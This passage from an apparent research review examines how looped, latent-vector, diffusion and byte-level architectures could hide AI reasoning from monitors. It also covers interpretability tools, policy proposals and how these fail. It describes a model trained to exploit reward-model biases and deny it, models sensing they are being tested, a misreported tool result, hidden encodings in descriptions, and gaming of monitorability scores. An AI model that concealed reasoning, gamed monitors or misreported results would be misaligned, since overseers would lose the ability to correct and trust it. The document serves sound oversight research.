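Developers may need fewer loops. Zhang (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, compares the model's final prediction with its prediction after an earlier loop, and favours tokens that gained support between the two. This raised Ouro's score on a mathematics competition from 61.9 to 73.3 percent without retraining. It also let models match their usual performance with half as many loops, saving 22.5 to 48.2 percent of the computation. Halving the loops would also shorten the chain of unreadable computation, though a developer might prefer to keep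 all of them for the better scores.

**Latent feedback** lets a model do more reasoning per written token. Huang and colleagues present it as a way to get more out of the same compute and data, and Wang and colleagues found that their models often write shorter reasoning. The main drawback is that the model has to process some of the training text more than once. Wang and colleagues gave a quarter of the batches a second pass, which adds about 25 percent more computation for the same amount of text, assuming every pass takes equal computation. A developer would accept this if the model learned enough extra from each text to make up for it.

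Models with latent feedback could be harder to serve. Many providers speed up their models by having a small model guess the next several tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. With latent feedback, the large model can't check the fifth token properly until it has the top hidden state from the fourth, so the provider would lose some of the speed-up or have to run extra passes. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem because it also processes long texts the model has already written.

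Diffusion can be faster because the model finishes many tokens in each pass. DiffusionGemma completes a canvas of 256 tokens in about 12 passes, or about 21 tokens per pass, while an ordinary model with no added speed-ups completes one. But every pass covers the whole canvas, so the model processes each position about 12 times. If only one person is waiting for an answer, the chips usually have spare capacity and this extra work adds little time. On a busy server, the extra work takes up capacity that other users' requests could have used. Diffusion is therefore most attractive when speed for one user matters more than the cost of serving many.

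**Bytes** appeal least to developers who mainly care about performance in English. A plain byte-level model takes four or five times as many steps as a token-based one to write the same text, and grouping the bytes removes only part of this extra work. Models converted from tokens to bytes have also lost a little accuracy on some standard tests, though the byte-level Qwen became much better at manipulating letters.

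Developers can also get some of the benefits of larger units without changing the finished model. Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* describes a method in which the model trains first on groups of neighbouring tokens, then on ordinary tokens for the rest of the run. A model with 10 billion parameters, about a billion of them active, reached a lower loss than it did with conventional training, in 40 percent of the time. The finished model works like any other token-based model, so the usual oversight tools still apply. Methods like this weaken the case for giving up tokens to save money.

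Some developers might also want to hide their models' reasoning from competitors. Distilling a model means training a smaller model on its outputs, and Kahn explains that unreadable reasoning makes this harder. American companies have accused Chinese ones of copying their models' chains of thought in this way. But a company can prevent this by keeping the chain of thought private, as OpenAI has done since its first reasoning model. Pachocki writes that OpenAI did so mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to look good, and secondarily to prevent distillation. Switching to vectors would add little protection from competitors, and the company's own monitors could no longer read the reasoning.

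Kahn also mentions Prefix Sliding, a technique that keeps the prompt and the last several thousand reasoning tokens but discards many of those in between. This saves memory while the model still reasons in tokens. The model can no longer read the discarded text, but the developer can still save it for a monitor. If the developer keeps the full log, Prefix Sliding is therefore a much smaller threat to oversight than reasoning in vectors.

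### The head start of written reasoning

Models have learned from an enormous amount of text in which people explain things step by step, but there is no comparable supply of human reasoning in vectors. Models that reason in vectors have mostly had to learn from written solutions. In experiments by Dilgren and Wiegreffe, these models gained far less accuracy from reasoning in vectors than from writing out the steps.

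This gives developers a practical reason, apart from safety, to keep the chain of thought. That reason may not last, because reinforcement learning can reward a model for correct answers without giving it any text to imitate. With enough of this training, a model might find ways to use vectors that it would not have learned from written explanations. The experiments so far have been too small to show whether this would happen in a frontier model.

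Looping and latent feedback avoid most of the problem because the model can still write. It keeps what it learned from human text and does additional computation in its layers or in the vectors it feeds back. A developer can also add such a mechanism to an existing model with little further training, as Cai and colleagues did. These designs are therefore much more likely to spread than ones that replace the chain of thought altogether.

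### Where the designs are in use

Developers of frontier models rarely publish their architectures, so the absence of a known case is only weak evidence that none has moved away from tokens. Among open models, looping is the most widely used of the designs that reason in vectors. Examples include Huginn, ByteDance's Ouro and Nanbeige4.2-3B, a 2026 model that Raschka discusses.

| Design | Deployed frontier models | Released open models | Mainly in papers |
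|---|---|---|---|
| Looping | GPT-6 Astra, according to The Information | Ouro, Huginn, Nanbeige4.2-3B | Versions with many more loops at large scale |
| Latent feedback | None known | None known | Full-bandwidth transformer, temporal residual |
| Vectors instead of written reasoning | None known | None known at large scale | Coconut, CODI, SIM-CoT |
| Text diffusion | None known | DiffusionGemma, LLaDA, Dream | Larger canvases |
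| Bytes | None known | ByT5, Bolmo | Conversions of larger models |
| Images and sound | Common as input and output | LongCat-Next, MOSS-Speech | Generated pictures as steps in reasoning |

As far as outsiders can tell, frontier developers are not abandoning tokens. The one reported change lets a model do more computation between tokens, and its output would still look like ordinary text to an outsider. A second looped model, or a version of Astra with twice as many loops, would look the same. The only visible signs of the extra computation might be shorter chains of thought and better answers without a chain of thought, and better pretraining can produce both.

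## What could replace readouts through the vocabulary?

The logit lens takes little work to apply because every token-based model already has a mapping from hidden states to tokens. A replacement would need another way to interpret hidden states, such as labelled examples, a second model that describes the states, or records of what the model did. Researchers have tried most of these options only on models that write ordinary tokens, so claims about their value for other designs are often predictions.

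### Linear probes

Probes have the best record so far. In the experiments on latent reasoning, a probe at the answer position was the most reliable way to tell whether a model had followed a hint.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found something similar in two token-based models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The models immediately answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint, and a second run without the hint showed whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this influence in the hidden state. Three methods that turn the same state into text, including the logit lens, recovered little information about it.

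Probes need labelled examples, which can be hard to get. Researchers can get them for hints by running the model twice, but nobody has thousands of confirmed cases of a model planning to deceive its developer. Researchers therefore have to train a probe for deception on staged examples, and it may learn to detect the staging instead. Overseers can also train probes only for dangers that someone has thought of. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) add in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that finding information in a state doesn't explain how the model uses it.

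Probes also go out of date. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports that probes fitted to a model did little better than guessing within 1,500 steps of further training. The information was still in the model, and a linear conversion between the old and new states, fitted without labels, restored the probes in all nine tests. The same repair might let a developer keep its probes when it converts a token-based model to bytes, because both versions can process the same text and supply matching pairs of states.

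### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds features without labels, but a feature is of little use until it has a name. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a pipeline in which language models label the features and score the labels. The labeller needs examples it can interpret, but in Coconut, six vectors follow the question with no text beside any of them. The questions that activate a feature could be given to the labeller, but they wouldn't show what the model was doing at that step. One alternative is to strengthen a feature and name it by how the answer changes.

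Sparse autoencoders have been disappointing as auditing tools. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. This target model had been trained partly on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the models that score answers during training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The target had learned to exploit these biases and deny doing so. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the target knew it was exploiting documented flaws.

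A sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help the agent in any version of the exercise. It gave the agent a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of a biased scoring model. In earlier work, an autoencoder did help when its own training data included the invented documents, but an overseer who doesn't know what a model is hiding can't count on having such data.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more basic failure. The researchers copied five features from one prompt to another to try to change which verb GPT-2 preferred. With standard features, this failed on all 512 prompts. Two variants worked 9 and 7 percent of the time.

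The evidence is better for diffusion models, because strengthening labelled features changed what Dream and LLaDA wrote. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also see simplicity as an advantage of sparse autoencoders, which only split a state into parts and so probably have less opportunity to add information that isn't in the state than a language model describing it.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. The idea comes from *LatentQA*, which presents it as an alternative to probes that can output only a number or a single token. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained more general versions.

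The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and one placeholder for each hidden state under study. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the hidden state v to the oracle's own state h at the placeholder:

new h = h + |h| × v / |v|

The bars stand for a vector's length. The rescaling gives every added state the same relative strength, whichever layer it came from.

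The training set contained about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a system prompt that the oracle couldn't see, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that required predicting the words just before or after the states the oracle received. Researchers can generate the prediction tasks from any text. Training took only 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. Some of these models played Taboo, a game in which they hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. On a task with hidden instructions, the margin was smaller, at 59 percent against 52 percent. The oracle was not trained on states from any fine-tuned model, so its skill is fairly general.

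An activation oracle also tends to answer when it has little information, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* found that 49.4 percent of answers were generic. Asked what a model was uncertain about, the oracle often replied that the model was "uncertain about its calculations", which fits almost any mathematics problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rephrasing a question could change their own oracles' scores by 10 percentage points. In one case, an oracle asked to explain a model's answer about bypassing electronic locks invented a story about memorable brand names.

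Even a correct answer may not come from the model's deeper state. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to text inversion, where the oracle infers the nearby words and answers from them. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a Taboo experiment with a related tool in which three models with different secrets produced three different descriptions of the same text. Text inversion can't explain that result, though it may explain others.

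An oracle may also be unable to put into words a concept that is in the state. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes such blind spots in fine-tuned oracles. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tries to reduce vagueness and hallucination with better training conversations and states from several layers, but presents this as a partial remedy.

An oracle can accept any vector of the right size, so interpreting latent reasoning seems a natural use for it. But the prediction task has no direct equivalent there, because the only words around a vector in the middle of Coconut's reasoning are the question and the answer. An oracle trained on ordinary text might still work if the vectors resemble ordinary hidden states, as some experiments suggest they do.

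### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder doesn't need a question as input. It consists of two language models, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic train together in a loop.

The first, the verbaliser, starts as a copy of the target model. It receives one hidden state in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, is a copy of the target's lower layers. It sees only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training then reduces the difference:

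loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

Here h is the original state and ĥ is the rebuilt one, both scaled to a length of 1. Training can correct the reconstructor directly, but not the verbaliser, because the description consists of sampled tokens. The verbaliser instead learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller difference between h and ĥ.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

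FVE = 1 − loss / (loss from always guessing the average state)

If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the autoencoder gives 0.15, the score is 0.7. The trained autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss does not require readable text, and some early runs produced garbled descriptions even as their scores rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They show Claude Opus 4.5 a passage and ask what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of it, then train the verbaliser to produce such answers from the hidden state. A penalty later discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from this initial training. The descriptions are readable because the verbaliser first learned from another model's guesses, but those guesses may also bias them.

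Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, the autoencoder's description of its internal state already mentioned "rabbit". They changed this to "mouse", edited related words to match, and reconstructed a model state from each description. Adding the difference between the two to the model's actual state changed the rhyme about half the time, so the description had captured something the model was using.

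In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Russian appeared in the descriptions long before the answer began, so the researchers looked for and found training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

The autoencoder's descriptions also contained signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. The researchers generated descriptions at 50 random positions in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model had never mentioned a test. Only 2 of 50 transcripts from everyday coding were flagged, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. When the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, the share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same.

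In the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, agents with the autoencoder could find the hidden objective without searching the training data, which they couldn't reliably do with other tools. But an autoencoder for a later layer revealed only some of the individual biases and never the idea that connected them.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gave the verbaliser both states from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions. This improved results on most tests, including one on recovering secret words, but it didn't help the verbaliser show whether a misleading hint had caused an error.

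Describing one state takes about 500 tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens. Other designs would require even more descriptions. Describing one layer of DiffusionGemma at all 256 positions over 12 steps would take about 1.5 million tokens for a single canvas. A byte-level model has four or five times as many positions as a token-based one for the same text.

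Bazzani and Mossing reduce the number of descriptions needed by averaging neighbouring states and describing the average. When Qwen3-8B invented a record because its tool was broken, signs of the invention appeared throughout the passage, and averaging made them easier to find until the averaging window grew longer than the passage. In Taboo, the secret word showed up mainly at one position, so averaging diluted it. An overseer would have to know roughly how long a thought lasts before choosing the window.

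The method needs a model that can write, so it suits byte-level models, looped models and multimodal language models better than a network that produces only motor commands. The first stage of training is a problem for Coconut's vectors. Claude can suggest what a model is thinking at the end of a passage, but it can infer little about what the fourth vector holds from a passage that contains only the question.

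### A description can be fluent and wrong

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions had no support in the source text or contradicted it. For a passage about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave three different names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

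Yet the same descriptions were informative enough for a reader model that saw nothing else to pick the passage's true continuation out of ten at least 96 percent of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that the general theme is right more often than the details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring positions. They therefore read descriptions for themes. But the difference between a model planning to obey an instruction and planning to evade it can be a matter of detail.

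These error rates cover claims about the text, which anyone can check. The claims that matter most for oversight are about what the model is thinking, and there is usually nothing to check those against. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't check an explanation directly, so it uses reconstruction as a substitute.

**Reconstruction doesn't solve this.** Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can show whether a monitor will learn the truth. Suppose the verbaliser swapped "spider" and "ant" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the state. The score would be the same, but a person reading the descriptions would get the animal wrong every time. Denamganaï also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started an autoencoder on implausible descriptions. It rebuilt states nearly as well as the standard version, but only about a tenth as many of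 its claims were plausible.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify a state while misdescribing what the state does. Similarly, a library shelf mark identifies exactly one book without describing its contents.

Denamganaï tested this by having monitors choose between a true account of a conversation and fluent versions with one or two details changed. A score of 0 percent means the monitor did no better than with shuffled evidence, and 100 percent is perfect.

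| What the monitor read | Score against close rivals |
|---|---|
| The transcript | 92–100% |
| The autoencoder's description | 12% for Qwen, about 25% for Gemma |
| An activation oracle's answer | 19% |
| The logit lens's tokens | at most 7% |

When the task was only to pick out the right conversation, monitors using Qwen's autoencoder scored 58 to 74 percent.

In 1,517 tests, Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It did in only about 2 percent of them. This is a lower bound, since the method often misses information that is known to be present, but it suggests that the score depends mostly on the gist. Paraphrasing had little effect on the reconstruction, but it got much worse when the content words were missing.

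Lek and colleagues describe another gap. Suppose a state could point north, south, east or west. Narrowing it to "east or west" is useful, but the average of those two directions is zero, the same as the average of all four. The description doesn't improve the reconstructor's best single guess, so the verbaliser gets no reward for it. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also rewards descriptions for narrowing down the possible states. It kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

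More training may not help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed steady during training, while Lek and colleagues saw unsupported claims increase in three new runs. Bazzani and Mossing found that, late in training, descriptions became less informative about methods for solving mathematics problems, even as reconstruction improved. They then rewarded the verbaliser for true claims about the text, which made its checkable claims considerably more accurate, but the descriptions became vague when they did this throughout training. A verbaliser could also learn to make more accurate claims where a judge can check them without becoming more accurate elsewhere.

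Redwood Research wanted to close a loophole in which a developer turns each vector into English and back between reasoning steps. A developer could do this with an autoencoder, so Redwood's rule excludes descriptions that training has strongly optimised to encode vectors.

The vectors contain far more information than an ordinary summary can express. A description of 500 tokens from Gemma 4's vocabulary can carry at most about 9,000 bits, while a state of 4,000 numbers takes up 64,000. Training therefore rewards the pair for using every available difference in wording. The choice between "eight legs" and "8 legs", which a person would read as the same claim, could come to stand for something unrelated to spiders.

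The evidence for such codes is mixed so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled, paraphrased and translated their descriptions, and reconstruction worsened only slightly. Denamganaï found private conventions in one of two released autoencoders. Dingeto tested a small artificial setting in which the truth was known exactly, and private conventions appeared in all five standard runs. A separately trained reconstructor could not use the false wording, which gives overseers a practical test for codes. The risk of codes would probably grow if the text carried the model's reasoning, because performance would then depend on how much information the text could hold.

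### Watching what the model does

Action monitoring doesn't depend on how the model reasons, so it avoids the problem of translation. But monitors generally do far worse without the chain of thought, although monitors given only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The main gap in logs is the model's motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case where Opus 4.6 used a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The log shows that the model misreported the tool's result, but this is consistent with both a plan to deceive and confidence in its own arithmetic. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer, and other tools showed that the model had worked out 491 beforehand. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy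 but hadn't planned to deceive.

An overseer can learn more about causes by running experiments. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes a system that finds unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt and measures what changes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers because the names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", misled it. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2.

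This method needs no access to hidden states, so it should work for all four designs if someone can judge the output. It is harder to use on an agent that has worked for days or changed things in the outside world, because the overseer has to recreate the situation. A model might also notice that it is in a replay. The experiments explain behaviour that has already appeared, so they can't reveal a plan the model hasn't yet acted on.

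The experiments also tested whether tools that read hidden states help an AI agent predict if a given edit would change a model's behaviour. The agent did as well with only the transcript as it did when it could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. This held for two target models and three families of agent. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other. The autoencoder's output explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed behaviour.

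This conflicts with the good results on planted secrets. Fine-tuning a model to hide one word may leave an unusually clear trace, whereas ordinary behaviour has many small causes spread over a prompt. Overseers of real models probably face the second situation more often.

### Training a model to stay readable

Instead of building a better translator, a developer could train the model to need less translation. For written reasoning, Anwar and colleagues (2026) provide a way to state the goal. As Denamganaï summarises their work, a chain of thought can help a monitor only through what it adds to the prompt about the behaviour in question. In the notation of information theory, this is conditional mutual information:

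I(Y; C | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

X is the prompt, C is the chain of thought and Y is the behaviour, such as whether the model cheats. H measures the remaining uncertainty about Y. If a monitor that has read only the prompt puts the chance of cheating at 50 percent, its uncertainty is 1 bit. If reading the chain of thought always makes the monitor 90 percent sure one way or the other, and it is right 90 percent of the time, about 0.47 bits remain, so the chain of thought has supplied about 0.53 bits.

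Anwar and colleagues also showed that further training can raise monitorability. But mutual information has the same weakness as reconstruction. If a model always wrote "blue" before cheating, the text would carry all the information needed to predict the cheating, but only a monitor that knew the code could use it. A developer should therefore measure how much a particular monitor can infer from plain English. As with a probe, the developer also has to choose in advance which behaviour to look for. The approach suits any design that still writes out its reasoning, including looped and byte-level models, but not designs like Coconut that replace the text with vectors.

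Hidden states can also be a target for training. Dingeto's method, RECAP, attaches simple classifiers to the model while it trains:

total loss = language loss + w × classifier errors

The weight w controls how much the classifiers count. Training changes the model as well as the classifiers, so the model learns to keep the chosen content easy to find. Dingeto tried this on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 64 chosen words. New probes, fitted afterwards, detected the words with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 normally. Any decline in language prediction was too small to distinguish from zero.

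Such a probe can also check a verbaliser's claims. When an adversary edited descriptions to include false claims while keeping their reconstruction scores high, the probe still separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95. Without the special training, the probe did no better than guessing.

A seemingly similar idea failed badly. Dingeto trained the model to make its hidden states match their own reconstructions, which should have made the descriptions more accurate. The states became easier to describe because they lost content that probes had been able to read, though the model predicted text as well as before.

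RECAP doesn't depend on a vocabulary, so a developer could apply it to vectors, patches or a robot's states. This has indirect support from Ouro, whose loops are readable where training rewarded them, and from speech models, which keep their link to words when they train on mixed data. But the presence of a word is much easier to define than an intention to deceive. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) goes further by building models from sparse units that are meant to be legible from the start.

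### How good does a replacement have to be?

Written reasoning isn't a complete record either. When nobody pointed out an influence on a model's choice, Duzan and Stickland's monitor caught as few as 5 percent of cases. Šekrst and Geld argue that with both chains of thought and natural language autoencoders, training produces text to accompany a process, and people mistake it for a report on that process. It would therefore be unfair to reject a new tool for flaws that written reasoning shares.

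Written reasoning has one advantage over a verbaliser's descriptions. A model uses its chain of thought, so on a long enough problem it will do worse if it leaves out steps it needs. A verbaliser writes its description afterwards, with no effect on the target, so the target performs just as well even if the description is false.

Even so, a tool only has to beat the available alternative, which for a model that reasons in vectors may be only reading the question and the model's answer. In an encouraging example from Bazzani and Mossing, Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying a writer's native language from descriptions of its own hidden states than from the essay itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better than Qwen from the essay alone, so some of the benefit might disappear with a better reader.

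The experiments with edited prompts are less encouraging. Most of them used models that answered without a chain of thought, so the agent had little more than a question and an answer to work with, and the tools still didn't help.

The tools work better together. A probe uses little enough compute to run all the time and raise an alarm. A natural language autoencoder can then suggest what might be happening, and an experiment can test the suggestion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using descriptions as a source of hypotheses to confirm by other means, and researchers found the faulty Russian training data this way.

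In the table, "evidence" means researchers have tested the approach on that kind of model, and "expected" means the judgment is based on how the model works or on results from ordinary token-based models.

| Candidate | Bytes | Vectors and loops | Diffusion | Images, sound, movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Expected; best at the ends of words | Evidence: detect hint-following, but weaken on new data | Expected; timing will matter | Evidence: detect tone of voice |
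| Sparse autoencoders | Expected; chunks may complicate labels | Expected; little text for labelling | Evidence: named features change the output | Evidence, mixed: some features explain robot failures, others mislead |
| Activation oracles | Expected | Expected, if vectors resemble ordinary states | Expected | Expected for language models, doubtful for separate movement networks |
| Natural language autoencoders | Expected, at a higher cost | Expected, but hard to train and check | Expected, at a very high cost | Expected for language models, doubtful for separate movement networks |
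| Actions and experiments | Expected; little changes | Evidence for actions from Astra, if it is looped; expected for experiments | Expected | Expected, if a judge can assess the output |
| Training for readability | Expected; the model still writes text | Evidence: loops are readable where training rewarded it | Expected; current drafts are mostly readable without it | Evidence: mixed speech and text data keep words findable |

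## What should developers disclose when they change architecture?

Most tools that could replace vocabulary readouts need a model's hidden states. Outsiders can't get those from a closed model, and they usually can't learn its architecture either. For Astra, they have only an anonymous source's account and one figure from OpenAI, which puts the model's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

A developer can calculate a model's opaque serial depth before training. Measuring monitorability gives better evidence, but the developer can do that only once it has paid for the model and wants to release it, when the evidence is hardest to act on.

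### What Redwood Research asks for

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) called on AI companies to report their models' depth regularly. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal research prototypes. Redwood wants prototypes included because research on new designs moves quickly and a company loses less by dropping a design early.

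Each company would publish the rough range of depths across these models, including the depth of the deepest one in more than trivial use. It would also publish its method and apply it to open models, so that outsiders have results to compare with the company's own. Depth does not capture some kinds of hidden communication, so the company would also disclose whether its agents exchange vectors, keep shared memories as vectors, or receive parts of one another's caches.

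An outside evaluator would verify all this, possibly without seeing the architecture. Redwood thinks interviews with employees could be enough, if employees also had a way to tell the evaluator that a statement was false.

OpenAI's figure for Astra falls well short of this. OpenAI gave no method for it, no outsider has confirmed it, and it covered the company's "frontier models", which may or may not include prototypes.

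Companies could also report how much a new design improves capability without a chain of thought (no-CoT capability) compared with overall capability, using an index that combines many benchmarks. If past models gained 8 no-CoT points for every 10 points overall, and a new design gains 20 for the same 10, the design has made hidden reasoning much easier than ordinary progress would have. This comparison can also detect changes in training, which depth does not measure.

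Redwood also asks companies to share their evidence on monitorability about every six months, and perhaps whenever a new method makes a near-frontier model much deeper. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments, and publish their findings with trade secrets removed.

Each company would also publish a policy explaining which designs it thinks could allow much more hidden reasoning, what evidence would clear such a design, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood would also like to know roughly what share of research computing and staff goes into these designs. The policy may be the most valuable part of the proposal, because a company would have to choose its standard before seeing the results.

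### Other recommendations to developers

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers publish monitorability results in system cards and use them in decisions about training and release. Under this recommendation, a developer that released a model whose new architecture had no monitorable chain of thought would explain the decision in the system card. If monitorability fell during training, the developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint.

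Korbak and colleagues warn that a firm commitment to keep the chain of thought in its current form could rule out some safety improvements. For example, if supervising a model's reasoning greatly improved its alignment and only slightly reduced its monitorability, a developer might reasonably accept the loss.

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on interviews with 25 experts and concludes that current oversight will probably erode unless someone intervenes. In a summary of the report, Taylor counts more than twenty ways this could happen. Developers should therefore state which properties of a model each safety claim relies on, and forecast whether those properties will last. For example, the argument that a model is safe because it has to write out its plans might not hold for a looped successor, and without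 a forecast this could go unnoticed.

The report also recommends that developers keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, and save enough logs for investigators to reproduce an incident. For a model with an opaque memory bank, those logs would have to include the stored vectors. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will become dominant, which is a good reason to develop other oversight methods now.

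In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) want companies to give qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers, both raw chains of thought and relevant details of the architecture. They compared 21 possible disclosures, scoring each from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The table shows five of these disclosures, with their scores on three of the criteria and their totals out of 25.

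| Disclosure | Informative | Outsiders can verify it | Companies likely to agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to raw chains of thought | 5 | 5 | 4 | 22 |
| Architecture specifications | 4 | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| Share of reasoning done in vectors | 5 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| Whether a translator for the vectors exists | 4 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Training pressure on the chain of thought | 5 | 1 | 2 | 12 |

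Small differences between the scores mean little, since the scores are largely the researchers' own judgement. Access to chains of thought scored much higher than the rest, but a looped model can write a clear chain of thought that it barely needs. Davies and Bearman therefore ask companies to disclose the architecture as well, though they expect them to resist.

### The case for a red line

Some people would go further than disclosure and say that no developer should trade readable reasoning for performance. They can grant that one extra loop through a model's layers does little harm. But they worry that readable reasoning could disappear without anyone deciding to give it up, because the next loop will look just as harmless and a company whose rivals run their layers twice has a reason to run its own three times.

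Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki himself has warned against a race towards AI that can't be monitored. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that, for the sake of accountability, capability gains cannot come at the expense of our ability to scrutinise AI.

The steps can also be large. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that AISI found Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed problems of about 6 minutes at most. A jump of that size could happen between two of Redwood's six-monthly reviews.

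A ban is fairly easy to reconcile with commercial secrecy, because a company only has to confirm that it doesn't use a forbidden design. Competition is a bigger obstacle. Davies and Bearman point out that most leading developers seem to value monitorability, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it unless its competitors do the same. They had American companies in mind, and an agreement among those companies wouldn't bind ByteDance, which has already released a looped model.

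It is also hard to decide what a rule should forbid. Better pretraining lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, so a ban on anything that reduces monitorability would forbid much ordinary progress. A ban on looping alone would be easier to apply, but running every layer twice adds only about as much depth as three or four years of normal growth. A developer could satisfy a rule that only required tokens between steps by using abstract chain of thought, whose invented symbols nobody can read.

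The argument for a red line is much stronger for designs like Coconut, where unreadable computation grows with every reasoning step. There is no natural place to stop between ten such steps and a thousand. Developers would also give up little by agreeing to a red line now, since no frontier model is known to work this way.

In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Google DeepMind's forum for writing on advanced AI, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue for a strong presumption in favour of readable reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, Shah and Dragan want commitments or possibly regulation to preserve transparent architectures, and would require a developer that departs from the chain of thought to show that monitorability hasn't suffered. This puts the burden of proof on the developer but doesn't forbid every new design.

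### Allowing some recurrence if developers measure the effects

A model that loops twice may still have to write out its reasoning on every task where it could do serious damage. If so, banning loops would give up better performance without improving oversight. Measuring how well a model's reasoning can be monitored would also detect declines from other causes, such as reinforcement learning, which a rule about loops would miss.

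Measuring monitorability protects people only if a bad result changes what the company does. Davies and Bearman take OpenAI's release of Astra, despite its lower monitorability, as a sign that reputational pressure may not be enough. OpenAI's disclosure did attract scrutiny, though, including from a US senator. Unless a company publishes a standard before the tests, outsiders can't tell whether any decrease in monitorability would have stopped the release.

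A standard that compares each model only with its predecessor can also let monitorability decline over time. If a company allows each new model to lose a tenth of its predecessor's monitorability score, five releases that all meet the standard could reduce the score to 59 percent of the original. Changes in depth compound in the same way, and five doublings make a model 32 times deeper. Companies should therefore compare every new model with the same public model.

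A fixed limit on depth would encourage developers to exploit what the depth figure leaves out, for example by adding agents that exchange vectors in parallel. Under Redwood's reporting threshold, a very deep prototype could also go unreported until it matched the best public models from six months earlier. Depth figures are more useful for finding deep models worth investigating than for proving that shallow ones are safe.

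Developers can also game monitorability scores, for instance by training a model to write reasoning that looks good in the test. Davies and Bearman try to limit this by asking for several kinds of result and letting each company choose its own tests. But scores from different tests can't be compared, a problem they found in their own review of current disclosures. One solution would be to have every company run the same public tests and let outside evaluators add secret ones.

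Companies would reveal less about their architecture under this approach, but outsiders would still need the raw chains of thought to check the results. In a pilot risk assessment, developers have already given METR access to internal models and their raw reasoning under agreed terms.

### Allowing designs whose states can be translated

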